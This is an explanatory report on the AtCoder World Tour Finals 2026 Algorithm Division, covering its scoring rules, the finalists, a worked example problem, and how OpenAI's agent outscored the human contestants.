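# The Algorithm Division problems of the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026 and how OpenAI's agent solved them

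## What was the 2026 Algorithm Division final, and how was it scored?

The AtCoder World Tour Finals are an annual programming competition in Tokyo. AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs online programming contests, invites the people who did best in them over the previous calendar year. The finals have two divisions. In the Algorithm Division, each problem has an exact answer, which a contestant's program must compute within a time limit. In the Heuristic Division, all contestants work on one task whose best possible answer is impractical to find, and they compete to write the program that scores highest.

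The 2026 Algorithm Division final took place on Thursday 9 July. Twelve people had seven hours to solve five problems. OpenAI entered an AI agent (a model together with the software that ran it) to work on the same problems in an exhibition match. The agent solved all five and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300.

### Exact-solution problems

Each problem describes a computation and specifies the format of the input and output. It also limits the size of the input, the program's running time, and its memory use. A contestant writes a program and submits it to AtCoder's automatic judge, which runs it on tests that contestants cannot see.

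A small invented problem shows why the limits matter. The input is a list of N whole numbers and a target K, and the program must print how many pairs of numbers in the list add up to K. N can be up to 200,000, each number is between 1 and 1,000,000, and the time limit is two seconds. For the list 3, 5, 1, 5, 3 and the target 8, the answer is 4, because each of the two 3s pairs with each of the two 5s.

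The obvious program tries every pair. With five numbers there are ten pairs, but with 200,000 numbers there are 200,000 × 199,999 / 2, or about 20 billion. A program that checked a billion pairs a second would take about 20 seconds, so it would fail even though its answer would be right.

A faster program reads the list once and tallies how often each number has appeared. For each number x, it looks up how many times K − x has already occurred, adds that count to the answer, and then records x in the tally. In the example, the five steps add 0, 1, 0, 1 and 2, for a total of 4. The largest input takes 200,000 short steps, which run in a small fraction of a second.

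A fast program can still give wrong answers. If every number in a list of 200,000 is a 4 and the target is 8, every pair counts and the answer is 19,999,900,000, but an ordinary 32-bit integer only holds values up to about 2.1 billion. A program that keeps its running total in such a variable will be correct on every small example and fail a hidden test like this one.

AtCoder's *Glossary* defines a program as "Accepted" only if it passes every test the organisers have prepared. The slow program above would get "Time Limit Exceeded", and the one with the overflowing total would get "Wrong Answer". Neither would earn any points, because contestants in this final received a problem's full point value for solving it and zero otherwise.

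Real limits are similar to the invented ones. For a contest in September 2025, AtCoder (2025) set a time limit of two seconds for three of the four problems and 15 seconds for the fourth, with 1,024 mebibytes of memory for each. A contestant can't get around a time limit by splitting the work among processors, because under AtCoder's *Rules* the running time is the larger of elapsed time and processor time. In a match between people and an AI system, a contestant with a great deal of hardware can use it to look for a solution, but the resulting program has to run on AtCoder's machine within the same time limit as everyone else's.

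### How the twelve finalists qualified

Invitations to the Algorithm Division went to the twelve people with the most points from the 2025 AtCoder Grand Contests (AGCs), AtCoder's hardest regular online series. Under AtCoder's system for the 2026 finals, the top 30 in each AGC received points called GP30, with 100 for first place, 75 for second, 60 for third, 50 for fourth, 45 for fifth, and so on down to 1 for thirtieth.

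People who tied in a contest shared the points for the places they occupied, so three joint winners would each get (100 + 75 + 60) / 3, or about 78.3. If someone missed a contest because they had helped to write it, AtCoder scaled up their points from the others. In a year with six contests, someone who helped to write one and earned 100 points in total from the other five would get 100 / 5 × 6 = 120. A tie for twelfth place went to the person with the higher year-end AtCoder rating, a number that summarises past results. The final was on-site only, and the next person on the list replaced anyone who could not come.

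There were six AGCs in 2025. AtCoder (2025) scheduled the first, AGC 071, for 30 March, and the last, AGC 076, followed on 28 December. All six carried the same weight, so a perfect year would have been worth 600 points. Nobody got close. These are the twelve who came through, with the scores and ratings from AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026):

| GP30 rank | Finalist | Country | GP30 score | AtCoder rating |
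|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tourist | Belarus | 277 | 3797 |
| 2 | ksun48 | Canada | 266 | 3670 |
| 3 | liuhengxi | China | 205 | 3285 |
| 4 | Kevin090228 | China | 185 | 3019 |
| 6 | ecnerwala | United States | 173 | 3619 |
| 7 | jiangly | China | 129 | 3607 |
| 8 | tour1st | China | 114 | 3381 |
| 8 | turmax | "Other" | 114 | 3370 |
| 8 | noimi | Japan | 114 | 3177 |
| 11 | gblaasnicse | China | 107 | 3162 |
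| 13 | Nachia | Japan | 98 | 3239 |
| 14 | peti1234 | Hungary | 89 | 3235 |

The handles tourist and tour1st (with a digit one) belong to different people. Ranks 5 and 12 are missing, presumably because two people could not attend and those ranked thirteenth and fourteenth took their places. Nachia and peti1234, at the bottom of the table, each reached the final with fewer points over the whole year than a single outright AGC win would have earned, which gives some idea of how hard it is to score in an AGC.

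The finalists did not expect an easy day. Asked about their hopes for the final, Kevin090228 wanted to solve at least one problem and peti1234 to reach a positive score. ksun48, second in the qualifying table, answered: "Lose gracefully to LLMs." (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT.)

Contestants were free to use AI for the first half of the 2025 AGC series. As late as July, AtCoder described the AGC rules as having "no restrictions on the usage of AI" in a notice in its *Post Archive* (2025). On 28 September, an AI solved problem C of AGC 073, and AtCoder (2025) attached an apology to the contest's announcement. The contest's writer, who goes by the handle maroonrk, explained the misjudgement in AtCoder's *About the AI Usage in AGC073*. maroonrk had known that AI was solving hard problems elsewhere, but had believed that good problems beyond its reach still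 existed and that a careful writer could choose them. maroonrk admitted in the post, "I didn't have the ability to identify such problems."

maroonrk let the results of AGC 073 stand, GP30 points included, because the contestants had broken no rule. AtCoder barred generative AI from AGC 074 onwards, and maroonrk planned extra contests to soften the effect on the year's table. Help from AI could therefore have moved some of the GP30 totals above, in either direction for any one person, and there is no way to tell by how much. maroonrk went on to write the problems for the 2026 final.

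### The contest day and the prizes

The contest lasted 420 minutes, up from 300 for the 2025 final, which also had five problems by maroonrk. AtCoder also raised the prizes. *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists 1,000,000 yen for first place (twice the 2025 amount), 300,000 yen for second and 100,000 yen for third.

The Humanity Prevails Award added 600,000 yen for a participant who both beat the AI and finished first. A finalist who had met both conditions would have received 1,600,000 yen in total.

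Non-finalists could try the same problems in an open mirror contest. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026) had the same length, point values and scoring rules as the final. Its results did not affect AtCoder ratings, and AtCoder hid the standings while the contest ran.

### OpenAI as sponsor and entrant

OpenAI sponsored the event in which its agent competed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). AtCoder billed the match as "Human vs. AI" and made it part of the final, so the agent and the finalists worked on the same five problems during the same seven hours.

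At the 2025 finals, OpenAI competed only in the Heuristic Division, in a match AtCoder (2025) announced as "Humans vs AI". OpenAI appears in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* (2025) as a sponsor wishing the contestants luck. It did not enter the Algorithm Division that year because its models were not yet good enough for those problems, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

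In the 2025 Heuristic final, OpenAI's model led for most of the ten hours but came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known online as Psyho. OpenAI won the 2026 Heuristic final, which ran over two days and ended on Wednesday night. Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would probably have needed at least a few more days to match the winning score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. The Algorithm finalists knew OpenAI had won when they started on Thursday. OpenAI won the Algorithm final too, and the organisers gave it two "humanity surrenders" awards.

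### Points first, then penalty

AtCoder ranked contestants by total points. The five problems were worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500, and a contestant's total was the sum for the problems solved, whenever in the seven hours the solutions came. Only between contestants with equal totals did time matter, through a tie-breaker called the penalty:

penalty = time taken to reach the current score + 5 minutes × number of incorrect attempts

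The contestant with the lower penalty ranks higher. Under AtCoder's general rules, a program that does not compile adds no penalty, and neither do incorrect attempts at a problem that the contestant never solves. In one of the rules' worked examples, a contestant solves A and B, fails three times on C, gives up on it and solves D at 88 minutes 22 seconds. The penalty is 88:22 because the failed attempts on C do not count.

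Take two imaginary finalists, Aya and Ben, who have each solved problems A and B and so stand level on 1,800 points:

| | A accepted | B accepted | Incorrect attempts at A and B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | minute 95 | minute 140 | 1 | 140 + 5 = 145 minutes |
| Ben | minute 50 | minute 130 | 4 | 130 + 20 = 150 minutes |

Ben reached 1,800 points ten minutes before Aya, but Aya ranks higher because Ben's three extra mistakes added 15 minutes. If Ben submits six wrong programs for problem D and never solves it, Ben's penalty stays at 150.

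Suppose Aya then solves problem C at minute 415, five minutes before the end, after two incorrect attempts at it. Her total rises to 3,300. Her penalty becomes 415 + 3 × 5 = 430 minutes, because the formula uses the time when her score last rose and all three of her incorrect attempts now count. Although her penalty is longer than the contest, she still ranks above everyone with 1,800 points, no matter how quickly they reached that score.

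The final was also "full-feedback": contestants learned during the contest whether each submission was correct and could retry a problem after failing. Together with the penalty rule, this meant that contestants risked little by guessing at a hard problem. A wrong guess added at most five minutes of penalty, and only if the contestant later solved the problem, whereas solving either of the two 2,500-point problems was worth more than solving A and B together. The same rule applied to the agent and the finalists. The penalty did not affect first place, because the agent finished 4,000 points ahead.

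## What were the five problems, and why were D and E rated exceptionally hard?

AtCoder's contest announcements and the press coverage don't describe the five tasks, and searches did not find the problem statements or editorials (official solution explanations). Anyone who entered the open mirror contest will have seen the statements, so they may well be public somewhere. Without them, the evidence of the problems' difficulty is mostly their point values and comments from two people who followed the match.

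### The point values

The organisers set each value before the contest, based on how hard they expected the problem to be. Because maroonrk wrote both finals, the values AtCoder published for 2025 are probably on roughly the same scale.

| | 2025 final | 2026 final | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 900 | +100 |
| B | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| C | 1,400 | 1,500 | +100 |
| D | 1,400 | 2,500 | +1,100 |
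| E | 2,000 | 2,500 | +500 |
| Total | 6,600 | 8,300 | +1,700 |
| Time | 300 minutes | 420 minutes | +120 minutes |

The first three problems were worth almost the same in 2025 and 2026. D and E accounted for 1,600 of the 1,700 points added in 2026, and each was worth 25% more than the most valuable problem of 2025. The organisers evidently expected both to be very hard.

The new point values also gave finalists more reason to gamble on a hard problem. In 2026, a finalist who solved D and one of the 900-point problems would have had 3,400 points, just ahead of someone who solved A, B and C (3,300). In 2025, the most valuable problem plus B was worth 3,000 points, less than the 3,200 for A, B and C.

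World Tour Finals problems have a reputation for difficulty even among contest winners. In AtCoder's profiles of the finalists, tourist named "Adjacent Xor Game", from the 2022 finals, as the most challenging problem they had ever solved, and hoped the 2026 finals would change that answer.

### What a problem of this kind looks like

According to The Decoder, Dębiak, who beat OpenAI's model in 2025, wrote on X that the on-site Algorithm finals are known for problems that take an extreme amount of thinking but are relatively easy to implement.

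Problem C of AGC 075, one of the six contests that decided who qualified for the 2026 final, gives an idea of this. AtCoder had barred generative AI by then.

The input is two lists of N whole numbers, with N up to 200,000. Numbers in the first list range from 1 to 1,000,000,000, and those in the second from 0 to 30. An arrangement pairs each number in the first list with a different entry in the second, which is the number of times to halve it, rounding down each time. Its total is the sum of the results. The program must count the arrangements that give the smallest possible total. This count can have nearly a million digits, so the program prints only its remainder after division by 998,244,353.

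Suppose the first list is 3, 4, 5 and the second is 0, 1, 2. There are six arrangements:

| Not halved | Halved once | Halved twice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 + 2 + 0 = 7 |

The smallest total is 6 and four arrangements reach it, so the answer is 4.

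Trying every arrangement takes too long for longer lists. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, and a program that checked a billion of them a second would need 77 years. The smallest total is easy to find by sorting both lists so that the largest numbers get the most halvings. The hard part is counting the other arrangements that give the same total.

**When an exchange costs nothing.** Take two numbers from the sorted arrangement and swap them. Both get at least as many halvings as the smaller one had, so do those first, and call the results p and q, with p no larger than q. One of the two now gets r further halvings. The sorted arrangement gives those to q and the swapped one gives them to p, so the totals are equal exactly when

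q − p = ⌊q / 2^r⌋ − ⌊p / 2^r⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If p and q are equal, this always holds. Otherwise the gap between them has to survive every halving. A gap of two or more always shrinks. A gap of one survives a halving only if the larger number is even: 3 and 4 become 1 and 2, but 4 and 5 both become 2. So two different values can change places for free only if q = p + 1 and q is divisible by 2^r.

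A contestant could prove this as above or write a slow program that lists the best arrangements for small inputs and look for a pattern in its output.

**One number describes each boundary.** The first block is the k places that get no halvings, and sorting puts the k smallest numbers there. Let m be the smallest number outside the block, and let x be m rounded up to the nearest even number. Everything inside the block is at most m and everything outside is at least m, so the only free exchange between different values swaps an x − 1 from inside with an x from outside. Only the number of such exchanges, g, matters.

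In the example, the first block holds the 3 and the smallest number outside is 4, so x is 4 and g is 0 or 1. If g is 0, 4 and 5 remain. Both become 2 after halving, so they can go in either order. If g is 1, 3 and 5 remain. They become 1 and 2 after halving, and can also go in either order. That makes 2 + 2 = 4 arrangements, as in the table.

The program now halves all the remaining numbers once. The places that needed one halving now need none, so they form the next block. The situation is the same as at the start, except that g copies of y = x / 2 have become y − 1. The program can therefore discard everything else about the first block and keep a table of the number of ways to reach each value of g. This is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem using a table of answers to smaller ones.

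Let z play the part of x at the new boundary, and let h be the number of exchanges there. Before any adjustment for g, suppose there are u copies of z − 1, of which c belong in the new block when sorted, and w copies of z, of which e belong there. The block has k places, and choose(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j things from n. The number of ways to fill the block depends on how y compares with z:

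| Case | Effect of the earlier exchanges | Ways to fill the block |
|---|---|---|
| y < z − 1 | None, because the altered numbers all go into this block | choose(u, c − h) × choose(w, e + h) × k! |
| y = z − 1 | g fewer copies of z − 1 | choose(u − g, c − g − h) × choose(w, e + h) × k! |
| y = z | g more copies of z − 1 and g fewer of z | choose(u + g, c + g − h) × choose(w − g, e − g + h) × k! |
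| y > z | Only g = 0 is possible | As in the first row |

The last case is easy to miss. If the smallest number outside the first block is 5, then x is 6 and y is 3. If the smallest number outside the second block is also 5, it is 2 after one halving, so z is 2. Swapping a 5 and a 6 across the first boundary adds 1 to the first block. In the sorted arrangement, that 6 would have been halved at least twice. Since 5 and 6 both become 1 after two halvings, nothing later makes up for the extra 1.

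For each h, the program multiplies the ways to reach each g by the ways to fill the block and adds the products. At the last block there is no boundary left, so the remaining numbers can go in any of k! orders.

Because g can't be larger than the block, the table has only about N entries over all the blocks. But combining every g with every h can still take billions of steps, which exceeds the time limit. Writing the choose terms as factorials makes a faster method possible. In the two slow cases, where y is z − 1 or z, each product then splits into a factor that depends only on g, one that depends only on h, and one that depends only on g + h or g − h. Adding up these products is equivalent to multiplying two polynomials, which the fast Fourier transform does quickly. This takes roughly N log N steps for each of the 31 possible numbers of halvings, or about 110 million steps in total for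 the largest input.

The finished program sorts two lists and runs a loop with a few cases, and contestants usually have the polynomial multiplication code ready to paste in. Someone who was told the method could write the program fairly quickly. To find the method, a contestant has to work out which exchanges are free, notice that the program only needs to store g, and spot the factorial trick.

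### The ratings of D and E

Dębiak, who was following the match from outside, judged D and E unusually hard even by AtCoder's standards. Two hours in, the agent had failed several times on them, and no finalist had solved more than one problem.

Borys Minaiev went further on the contest's livestream. He works on reasoning models at OpenAI and is a former world champion in the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. According to The Decoder, he said that D and E were well beyond the hardest AtCoder problems the team had previously come across. He was comparing them with OpenAI's own tests, in which the system had typically solved all the problems of an earlier contest in under an hour. It had handled A, B and C similarly this time.

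Minaiev, an OpenAI employee, was speaking while E was still unsolved and had an obvious reason to stress how hard the remaining problems were. But AtCoder had given D and E by far the highest point values before anyone attempted them, which supports the view that they were exceptionally hard for a final, though it doesn't establish that they were harder than every earlier AtCoder problem.

Both observers also based their judgments partly on how the agent was doing, and the problems that are hard for an AI system may not be the ones that are hard for people. Neither observer singled out C, which the agent solved without much trouble, but none of the twelve finalists solved it. At least one finalist solved D, which was worth 1,000 points more.

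## In what order, and how fast, did the agent solve them?

The agent solved A, B and C early, D after about three hours, and E last. Press reports give round times at best, so parts of this timeline are inferred:

| Time since the start | Event | Agent's total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The contest began | 0 | Exact |
| Before 2:00, probably within the first hour | The agent solved A, B and C, in an unknown order | 3,300 | Inferred |
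| About 2:00 | D and E were unsolved after several attempts | 3,300 | Approximate |
| About 3:00 | The agent solved D | 5,800 | Approximate |
| Between about 3:00 and 7:00 | The agent solved E, shortly after Minaiev left the livestream | 8,300 | Order reported, time inferred |
| 7:00 | The contest ended | 8,300 | Exact |

The two-hour and three-hour marks come from The Decoder, which drew on the updates Dębiak posted on X during the match. Only D and E were left at two hours, so the agent must have solved A, B and C by then. The one-hour estimate is based on Minaiev's comparison of those three problems with OpenAI's earlier tests, which typically took less than an hour.

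The only clue to when the agent solved E is Minaiev's departure from the livestream, and The Decoder doesn't give a time for it. Understanding AI confirms that the agent solved all five problems within the seven hours, which leaves a window of about four hours for E.

The three hours for D are time on the contest clock, which may differ from the time the agent spent on D. Neither outlet reports whether the agent worked on all five problems from the start or took them in turn. It spent about three hours on D if it worked on them all at once, but the figure could be closer to two if it started D only after finishing A, B and C.

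### The incorrect attempts

According to The Decoder, the agent had made "multiple attempts" at D and E by the two-hour mark. Dębiak was following from outside, so these were presumably programs that the agent had submitted and the judge had rejected. The agent may have written and discarded many others without submitting them. Neither outlet reports the final number of incorrect attempts or how they were split between the two problems.

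Each failure on a problem added five minutes to the agent's penalty once it solved that problem, but the penalty could matter only if a finalist reached the same total score.

After D, the agent had 5,800 points. A finalist could tie with it only by solving A, B, C and one of the two 2,500-point problems. If someone had done that at minute 400 with no incorrect attempts, their penalty would have been 400 minutes. The agent reached 5,800 points at about minute 180, so it would have needed 45 incorrect attempts on its four solved problems to fall behind. No finalist solved C, so none could tie with the agent, and its penalty didn't affect its rank.

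### When the agent's lead became decisive

After two hours the agent was stuck but still ahead, with 3,300 points. No finalist had solved more than one problem by then, and none ever solved C or E, so each had at most the 2,500 points for D.

That lead was far from safe, as the smallest totals that would have beaten the agent at each stage show:

| Problems the agent had solved | Agent's total | Smallest total that would beat it |
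|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3,300 | 3,400, from one 2,500-point problem and one 900-point problem |
| A, B, C and D | 5,800 | 5,900, from D, E and one 900-point problem |
| All five | 8,300 | None |

The best human, tour1st, finished with 4,300 points. Without D and E, the agent would have scored 3,300, and tour1st would have won the Humanity Prevails Award as well as first prize. Solving D put the agent 1,500 points above tour1st's final score with about four hours left. Solving E widened the final margin to 4,000.

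The two extra hours in the 2026 contest didn't decide the match either, at least on the agent's side. The agent would have solved D well within the five hours of the 2025 final, but it is unknown whether it would have solved E in that time.

### What Minaiev expected

Minaiev had expected the agent to solve every problem. He told the livestream that the result was "pretty unexpected", apparently because the agent was struggling so much with D and E. It did eventually solve them all. At the pace of OpenAI's earlier tests, it would have finished within about an hour, but it needed roughly three hours to solve its fourth problem.

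The difference may have arisen because the earlier tests were too easy. They used past competitions, whose solutions are often online and can end up in a model's training data. A model that has seen a solution, or a discussion of one, may solve the problem faster than an unfamiliar problem of the same difficulty. Minaiev didn't say which competitions OpenAI had used or whether they predated the model's training data.

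Novelty can't fully explain the delay on D and E, because A, B and C were just as new to the agent and it solved them at roughly its usual pace. The difficulty of D and E is the more likely cause.

### Dębiak's comment on the agent's persistence

The agent eventually solved D, which Dębiak saw as something new. According to The Decoder, he said that AI used to either solve a problem quickly or make no progress on it, and that this was no longer the case.

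The timeline supports his basic point. The agent had solved three problems after two hours and later solved the other two, which contradicts the belief that an AI system solves a problem quickly or never.

It is less clear that this was new in July 2026, because OpenAI had a similar result in September 2025 at the world finals of the ICPC, the university team contest. According to a statement by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the system's first answer was correct on 11 of the 12 problems, and it solved the hardest on its ninth submission, after eight rejections. The statement doesn't say how long that took. At AtCoder, the agent recovered from rejections on two of the five problems, and on at least one of them this took hours.

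The timeline also doesn't show whether the agent was making progress during those hours. A program with the right method and one small bug scores zero, as does a program with no useful idea, so at two hours the agent could have been close to solving D or far from it. It was probably missing an idea rather than fixing a bug, but this is a guess based on how problems in these finals usually take a lot of thought and little code.

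An agent that fails repeatedly can still reach a correct solution in at least two ways. It can learn from its failures, for example by finding a small input on which its program gives the wrong answer and working out why. Or it can keep making fresh attempts, each with a small chance of success, until one works. From outside, both look like a series of rejections followed by an acceptance. Dębiak's description fits the first better, since an agent that only keeps trying ideas from the same pool isn't getting any closer to a solution.

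Current systems can learn from failure. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines solutions. The method raised a small model's score on the 2025 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, from 291 to 468. OpenAI's agent is a different system and may work differently.

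The programs the agent submitted for D and E would be better evidence of whether it built on its mistakes or started afresh each time. If each rejected program kept the previous one's method and fixed a fault in it, the agent was probably building on its mistakes. Unrelated methods would suggest fresh attempts, though the agent could also have changed methods because it had ruled out the earlier ones.

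The three hours that D took are a poor guide to how long the agent would usually need for a problem that hard, because the match was a single run. An agent that depends partly on chance could solve D in one hour on a second run and in six on a third.

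## How did the human finalists do on the same problems?

The best human result came from tour1st, who solved A, B and D for 4,300 points. None of the twelve finalists solved C or E.

tour1st was not the favourite. Four finalists (tourist, ksun48, ecnerwala and jiangly) had clearly higher AtCoder ratings, and tour1st's 3381 was almost exactly the average of all twelve. ecnerwala had already won the World Tour Finals once. When AtCoder asked tour1st about their hopes for 2026, the answer was "Reach Top 11", which in a field of twelve means not coming last.

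The similarly named tourist, the top-rated finalist, is Gennady Korotkevich, whom tour1st named as a programmer they respect.

### The standings

A score of 4,300 means tour1st solved A, B and D. A, B and C add up to only 3,300, so the total must include D or E, which are worth 2,500 points each. It can't include both, because they add up to 5,000. The remaining 1,800 points are exactly A plus B, and the 2,500-point problem must be D because nobody solved E.

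In its text, The Decoder gives a score for only one of the twelve finalists. The others' totals are still fairly constrained, because with C and E unsolved a finalist could finish on only six different scores:

| Problems solved | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A or B | 900 |
| A and B | 1,800 |
| D | 2,500 |
| D and either A or B | 3,400 |
| A, B and D | 4,300 |

Every human finalist who solved problem D finished above everyone who didn't. tour1st was either the only finalist to solve all three problems or the one who solved them with the lowest penalty.

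No finalist had solved more than one problem after two hours, so tour1st must have solved at least two of the three in the remaining five hours. The slow start also shows that even the lower-scoring problems, A and B, were hard for people who had spent a year beating almost everyone else on AtCoder.

### Why did someone solve D when nobody solved C?

D was worth 2,500 points and C 1,500, which suggests that D should have been much harder. The agent's results fit this, but the human results don't. C also didn't look unusual beforehand, since it was worth about as much as the third problem in 2025.

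One possible reason is that the finalists spent their time on D. C was worth 1,500 points and D was worth 2,500, so someone who had finished A and B would maximise their expected score by choosing D if their chance of solving it was more than 60% of their chance of solving C. For example, a 12% chance of solving D was as good as a 20% chance of solving C. Since everyone needed more than two hours to solve a second problem, few people can have had time for a serious attempt at both C and D.

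It would be odd if all twelve had neglected C, though. Anyone who trusted the point values would have tried C next, and solving it would have put them ahead of everyone who had solved only A and B. Finalists who got stuck on D also had a good reason to switch to C.

Alternatively, C may have been hard for people for reasons that didn't affect the agent. Some problems need a long calculation, which a model can do quickly, or an obscure mathematical result, which it may have seen in training. D may instead have depended on an observation that a person could make with a few hours of thought.

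People also differ in what they find hard. According to their AtCoder profiles, tour1st likes problems that need interesting observations without being too tedious, peti1234 prefers problems that don't involve counting, and Nachia enjoys using data structures to speed up a solution. D may suit tour1st's taste, but this is only a guess without a description of the problem.

The organisers may also have underestimated C's difficulty. Point values are predictions, and someone who already knows a solution can easily misjudge how hard it is to find. The agent's early success makes it unlikely that C was harder than D for everyone. But C could have been harder for people than the organisers expected, perhaps because it was the kind of problem that suits AI, in which case both explanations would be true.

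It could also be luck. Suppose that each finalist had a 10% chance of solving C and a 5% chance of solving D, and that all these chances were independent. Then:

- the chance that nobody solves C is 0.9^12, or about 28%
- the chance that at least one person solves D is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%
- the chance of both is about 13%

So even if each finalist was twice as likely to solve C as D, the result in Tokyo would not be very surprising. Luck is a much weaker explanation if several people solved D. Under the same assumptions, the chance that nobody solves C and at least three people solve D is below 1%.

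The evidence counts against C being harder than D for everyone, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right. The finalists' submissions would help, since many rejected programs for C would show that people had tried it and failed. Finding only a few would be harder to interpret, because someone can think about a problem for hours without having anything to submit.

If enough people entered the open mirror contest and more of them solved D than C, luck would be an unlikely explanation for the same pattern among the finalists. But the mirror used the same point values, which gave entrants the same reason to choose D, so its results alone couldn't show whether C was hard or just neglected.

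### What "93% better" means

The agent scored 93% more points than tour1st, since 8,300 / 4,300 is about 1.93. This doesn't mean that it was 93% better at solving problems. The percentage depends on the point values and on whether each side solved one problem more or less:

| Comparison | Agent | tour1st | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual points | 8,300 | 4,300 | 93% |
| Number of problems solved | 5 | 3 | 67% |
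| The same solves at the 2025 point values | 6,600 | 3,200 | 106% |
| If the agent had not solved E | 5,800 | 4,300 | 35% |
| If tour1st had also solved C | 8,300 | 5,800 | 43% |

The agent also reached the maximum score, and a sixth problem could have widened the gap or left it unchanged. The totals don't reflect speed either. If tour1st had solved C and E in the last ten minutes, he would have tied the agent on points, even though the agent had solved three problems before any human had solved two.

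The 93% is especially misleading next to the result of the 2025 Heuristic final, which Dębiak won, scoring about 9.5% more than OpenAI's model. According to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025), Dębiak scored 1,812,272,558,909 points and the model 1,654,675,725,406. Comparing the two percentages could suggest that AI had gone from slightly behind to far ahead in a year.

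But the two divisions are scored differently. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) had a single problem, on which a slightly better program could earn a slightly higher score. In the 2026 Algorithm final, each extra problem solved added at least 900 points and an almost correct program added none, so large percentage gaps are normal even between people of similar ability. For example, a finalist who solved A and B has 100% more points than one who solved only A.

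Even within the Heuristic Division, the percentage margin of victory depends on the scoring formula. Dębiak would still have won if AtCoder had squared the final scores, but by 20%, and taking their square roots would have made the margin 4.7%.

A fair comparison over time would use the same division in both years, but OpenAI didn't enter the Algorithm Division in 2025.

### How equal were the conditions?

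The agent and the finalists had the same problems, the same seven hours and the same judge. The biggest known difference is computing power, and OpenAI has not published how much its agent used or what it cost.

Other entrants have been more open about costs. Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* put the computing cost of ALE-Agent's win at $1,300. The system beat 804 people in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, part of the regular online series for heuristic problems. That figure can't be used to estimate OpenAI's costs, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its agent's computing cost for the Algorithm final was closer to $1,000 or $1 million.

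A large computing budget would also have let the agent work on several problems at once. OpenAI's entry at the 2025 ICPC was a group of general reasoning models, according to The Decoder. If the 2026 agent also ran many attempts in parallel, it could have worked on C, D and E at the same time, while each finalist had to choose which one to work on.

Parallel work alone doesn't guarantee a better result, however. The twelve finalists also worked in parallel, for a total of 84 hours, and their combined correct solutions covered A, B and D. Those are worth 4,300 points, no more than tour1st scored alone. But the finalists each started from scratch and couldn't share ideas, so this isn't a fair test of what twelve people could do as a team. A team could have put two people on each of A and B and left eight for the harder problems.

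The agent had two smaller advantages. It didn't get tired, which matters in a long contest. GovTech reported that Dębiak described himself as "barely alive" after the ten-hour Heuristic final in 2025. The agent could probably also write programs faster than a person and so make more guesses. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) required contestants to wait at least five minutes between submissions. The contest page for the Algorithm final lists no such wait, only the five-minute penalty, which could not have changed the agent's rank. It is not known whether the agent took advantage of the lack of a wait.

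There is no evidence that OpenAI used its role as sponsor to see the problems early or influence which ones the organisers chose. An agent with advance access would probably not have failed repeatedly on D and taken three hours to solve it. According to Understanding AI, the organisers chose a problem for the Heuristic Division that was meant to favour humans. AtCoder also offered finalists a bonus for beating OpenAI's agent.

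Still, it would be easier to rule out special treatment if AtCoder had explained how it supervised the agent. On its contest page, AtCoder announces only that OpenAI's agent will take part. Google gave a little more detail about its entry at the 2025 ICPC. In a statement Willison quoted, it said its model competed remotely under the organisers' guidance, followed the contest's rules and started ten minutes after the human teams.

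Ginsburg likewise specified the limits for an AI system that attempted the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics during the competition. The system had the same time limit, internet access and number of submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. These limits make the comparison clearer, but they don't equalise computing power either.

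Some of the doubts about the Tokyo match have good answers. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev said that the agent had no internet access, so it could not have looked up solutions or asked anyone for help. The problems were new, so it could not have memorised the solutions from training data. Because the contest was live and AtCoder had announced the match in advance, OpenAI couldn't run the agent on the problems many times and publish only the best result.

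None of this accounts for the difference in computing resources. The match was a fair test of whether OpenAI's agent could outscore the finalists in seven hours with whatever resources OpenAI gave it. It doesn't show how the agent would have done on a budget comparable to a person's, and it isn't obvious how to set one. Basing it on a person's pay for seven hours, the energy their brain uses or the cost of their laptop would give very different limits.

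### The "humanity surrenders" awards

AtCoder apparently named its 2026 Humanity Prevails Award after what Dębiak wrote on Twitter when he won the 2025 Heuristic final, "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)". The award offered a 600,000-yen bonus in each division, but OpenAI won both divisions, so no finalist qualified for either bonus. At the ceremony, the organisers instead gave OpenAI a "humanity surrenders" award for each division.

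Dębiak said OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors" in the 2026 Heuristic final. The Decoder also quotes him on the Algorithm final, but it quotes none of the twelve people who competed in it. Their profiles record what they had hoped for. noimi, who felt they had barely qualified, wanted a good result, and Nachia wanted to stay calm and steady. ecnerwala's goal was "Win it all!" ksun48 had hoped to lose gracefully to LLMs, and did lose. tour1st had hoped not to come last, and finished first among the twelve.

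## What has OpenAI said about the agent?

Almost all the public information about the agent comes from one interview. Borys Minaiev, the ICPC world champion who works for OpenAI, gave it on the contest's livestream. The Decoder reports four claims, all in paraphrase:

- The agent's model was comparable to GPT-5.6.
- A small harness around the model scaled up its test-time compute, the computing it spent while working on the problems.
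- The system had no internet access.
- Six months earlier, OpenAI would not have been able to solve most of these problems.

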